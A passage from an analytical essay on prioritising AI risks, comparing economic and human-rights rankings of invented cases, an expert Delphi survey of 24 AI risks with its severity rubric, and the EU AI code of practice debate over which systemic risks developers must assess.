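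The extinction risk comes first because of its probability. If the chance were below 1 in 400 million, extinction would rank behind privacy in dollars, and nobody knows how to tell that chance from 1 in 10 million. The assumption about incomes matters less. If incomes averaged $12,000, which is closer to the real world, and the VSL fell proportionally, to $2 million, the extinction risk would cost $1.6 billion and still come first. Measured in logarithmic utility, the extinction risk would not change. An economist who also counted future people would rank extinction much further ahead.

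Someone who holds the distributive conception might weight losses more steeply than logarithms do, for instance by the inverse cube of income. A dollar taken from someone on $10,000 would then count 216 times as much as one taken from someone on $60,000. With these weights, the loss in the benefits case is equivalent to $32 billion, compared with $18 billion for automation, $8 billion for extinction and $200 million for privacy. With the square of income instead of the cube, extinction comes first, followed by automation at $6 billion and benefits at $3.6 billion. The cube is much steeper than the British Treasury's exponent of 1.3. The calculation also values each death at $10 million, whereas a prioritarian who regards people who die early as among the worst off would value their deaths more highly.

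The last column of the table follows the anti-aggregation view, judged ex ante, under which the strongest individual complaint decides. The workers whose jobs are automated have the strongest complaint, and consumers can't add up their $60 gains to outweigh it. Extinction comes last because avoiding a 1-in-10-million risk of death is worth only $1 to each person. But at Charles Jones's benchmark risk of 1 per cent, the figure is $100,000 and extinction comes first. Someone who judged ex post and ignored probability would put extinction first at either level of risk, because no other loss on the list is as bad as death.

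### The same risks as violations of rights

A human-rights lawyer would probably put the benefits case first. The system violates the claimants' rights to social security and equal treatment, and people on $10,000 may lose their homes before anyone repays the money. Privacy would come next if the companies had no lawful basis for using the data. Automation might not appear on her list, because workers generally have no right to keep a particular job.

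Parts of this order are open to dispute. The UN's severity criteria don't settle whether the gravity of a violation or the number of people affected matters more, so another lawyer could put 100 million slight violations of privacy above 10,000 serious ones. If the workers whose jobs were automated can't live adequately on $20,000, their government may be failing in its duties to them, even though their employers haven't violated anyone's rights.

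The extinction risk could come first, because the UN's rule puts severity before probability. It could also be left out altogether, because a state's duty to protect life covers reasonably foreseeable threats, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that a risk of 1 in 10 million, roughly an American's chance of being killed by lightning in a year, is too small to violate anybody's rights. That argument would be much harder to make about a risk of 1 per cent.

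### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

Real lists include risks whose size nobody knows. The expert survey described at the start used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then change their answers. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

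For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely she thought each level was over the next five years. She did this once assuming that organisations and governments would add no new safeguards against AI risks, and again assuming that they would take practical, cost-effective measures. The table gives the five risks with the highest mean severity, on a scale from 1 to 5.

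| Risk | Mean severity without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe without new safeguards | Chance of catastrophe with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competition that leads developers or states to release unsafe systems | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
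| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |

Only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth, so the order within the five means little. The experts put the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent or more for 18 of the 24 risks. Even with new safeguards, they put it at 5 per cent or more for all 24. Adding these percentages would be a mistake, because one disaster could count under several risks.

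*Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's summary of the survey results, argues that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. The two frameworks cited in the full paper are American guidelines on dam safety, which are mainly concerned with loss of life, whereas the survey's definition of catastrophe did not require any deaths.

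### One scale for ten kinds of harm

The experts judged severity with a rubric that covers ten kinds of harm: physical harm, damage to infrastructure, damage to property, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, differential treatment, and harm to human rights, democratic norms and privacy. The table shows four of these at the three highest severity levels.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Privacy |
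|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Breach affecting up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression or apartheid-like conditions | Breach affecting more than 1 million people, or widespread surveillance |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Total surveillance state, or global loss of privacy |

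The top level implies a value of $100,000 a life, a hundredth of the usual VSL. The implied value is about $1 million at the top of the substantial level and only $10,000 at the top of the severe level. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people, so it would be catastrophic by the financial measure, but its death toll would be at least 100 times too low to qualify by number of deaths.

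The financial threshold may have raised the ranking of some risks. One expert who rated false information pointed out that scams already cost Australia alone about $10 billion a year, so worldwide losses must be far above the catastrophic level. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, a million deaths would correspond to a financial threshold of $10 trillion, which scams would be much less likely to reach. But nobody can tell how far false information would then fall in the ranking, because the experts gave each risk one overall rating instead of rating each kind of harm separately.

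Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion. They raised it after six experts tested the survey, because estimates of current damage were already above that. The change left a gap between severe and catastrophic, so a loss of $50 billion now fits neither category.

Lawyers could object to the other columns. Institutionalised discrimination, which might affect millions of people for decades, counts the same as a few dozen casualties, and a leak of two million people's data counts the same as several hundred thousand deaths. A rights-based assessor may well refuse to say how many deaths equal one unjust institution, but anyone who fills in this scale has to accept the equivalences in the rubric.

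Mean severity also treats every step on the scale as equal, although the step from substantial to severe can take the death toll from 99 to a million. A risk that is certain to kill 50 people scores 3. A risk with a 25 per cent chance of killing 2 million people and a 75 per cent chance of only injuring some scores 2.75, even though it kills 500,000 people on average.

Of the four invented cases, privacy would score 4, and so would automation if the assessor counted only the workers' losses. The benefits case would score 3. Extinction, which came first in both dollars and logarithmic utility, would come last with a score of 1.0000004. Reporting the chance of catastrophe separately, as the study does, partly corrects this. By that measure, concentration of power ranks above competition between developers.

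Saeri and colleagues acknowledge many of the scale's weaknesses, including that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million, and that experts may have concentrated on whichever kind of harm was easiest to picture. The respondents were specialists in AI risk, not proven forecasters, and each rated the areas that probably worried them most. About 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 per cent for an AI catastrophe by 2030, but they counted only much larger harms, such as 800 million deaths.

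Experts could also disagree about what to compare a harm with. One described a statistical estimate of kidney function that makes some patients look healthier than they are, so fewer of them get transplants and more die waiting. The expert asked whether to count all those deaths, or only the extra deaths compared with the likely alternative, a costly blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover. This is the baseline problem in the comparative account of harm, and each expert has to choose a baseline because the rubric doesn't specify one.

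No column covers harm to animals or AI systems, although one of the 24 risks concerned the welfare of AI systems. Experts who rated that risk had to adapt the column on human rights, and many found this difficult. Saeri and colleagues therefore left this risk out of their main charts and warned readers not to take its low ratings to mean it is unimportant.

Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the experts' concerns but only 20th in severity. A missing column may explain this gap too, because the definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence and weaker social ties, and none of the rubric's ten columns covers either. The rubric also doesn't account for who bears a financial loss, so a billion dollars taken from pensioners without savings gets the same rating as a billion taken from investors.

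### Which risks must developers assess in the EU?

Rankings have legal consequences when regulators let developers skip lower-ranked risks. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a voluntary code of practice gives them one way to comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the code, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part.

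The third draft, published in March 2025, made only four risks compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyberattacks; loss of control over a model; and harmful manipulation. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) complained that the drafters had moved discrimination from the compulsory list to an optional one in this draft. The optional list also included privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material, intimate images made without consent, the environment and democratic processes. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, say discrimination was downgraded in the second draft, from December 2024. Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues are more likely to be right, since two of the three took part in the drafting.

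Under the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), developers would select the risks "significant enough to warrant further assessment and mitigation". The Centre for Democracy and Technology's European office explained in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that developers would have to define an unacceptable level of risk only for compulsory risks, not optional ones. Outside assessors would check only the risks a developer had selected, so they would not have to look for any it had wrongly left out.

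The politicians who negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission that they had never meant to make assessing risks to fundamental rights voluntary. The Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights. The politicians thought the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks the developers of those models must assess.

Campaigners also objected. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, warned that developers would pass responsibility to the companies that build products on their models. Those companies might not get the information they needed, because a developer could refuse to share findings about risks it had never selected.

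The drafters answered that other laws, such as the GDPR, could deal with the optional risks better. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they also argued that developers can't know about every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build applications should be responsible for violations of rights. Their main legal argument was that the Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Weaker models discriminate too, so on this reading ordinary discrimination is not a systemic risk.

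CDT replied that most of the AI Act's protections for rights apply to finished systems, not to the models inside them, and that EU platform law requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million users. It also cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. Some discrimination therefore grows with capability, so the drafters' test would not exclude it.

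The drafters' test resembles the comparative account of harm, on which the newest model leaves claimants no worse off if a weaker model would have refused the same people. The test is a reasonable way to find dangers that only the leading developers can prevent, but a poor way to decide which harms matter, because on the rights-based conception a claimant's complaint is no weaker if an older model would have wronged her too. The test also ignores how many people use a model, although a biased model with a billion users does more damage than an equally biased one with a thousand.

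The argument about other laws has turned out partly right, since the EU's recent ban on systems that make intimate images without consent covers one of the optional risks. But the ban required a separate change in the law, more than a year after the drafters finished.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, kept the four compulsory risks in the final safety chapter and replaced the optional list with a process. A developer that signs the code must:

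1. list the risks that could come from its model and be systemic, including risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole
2. analyse the nature and sources of these risks
3. identify which of them are systemic
4. add the four compulsory risks, whatever it has found

The developer must then analyse each risk it has identified, decide whether it is acceptable and, if not, reduce it. The appendices, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, include discrimination and privacy among the examples that developers must draw on when listing risks. They also list discriminatory bias as a possible source of systemic risk, but a systemic risk must still be specific to high-impact capabilities. Developers also consider how quickly a harm could spread and how hard it would be to reverse, the latter being similar to the UN's criterion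 of irremediability. None of the listed characteristics concerns whether the people harmed are poor or already disadvantaged.

In a statement published with the final text, the drafters defended their narrow reading as the core of the Act's definition. They had assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 developers, and feared that the Act's threshold, based on the computing power used in training, would soon cover hundreds of models.

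Torchio and Goodger welcome the final version because, they say, it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks. They overstate the change, because a developer can conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk but can't drop any of the four compulsory risks. They still want the next review, due by 2027, to add discrimination to the compulsory risks.

Suppose the biased benefits system runs on one of the most advanced models. The model's developer has to consider discrimination but may leave that risk out of the full assessment if it concludes that the risk is not specific to the model's advanced capabilities. The developer must assess loss of control even if it believes the chance of extinction is only 1 in 10 million.
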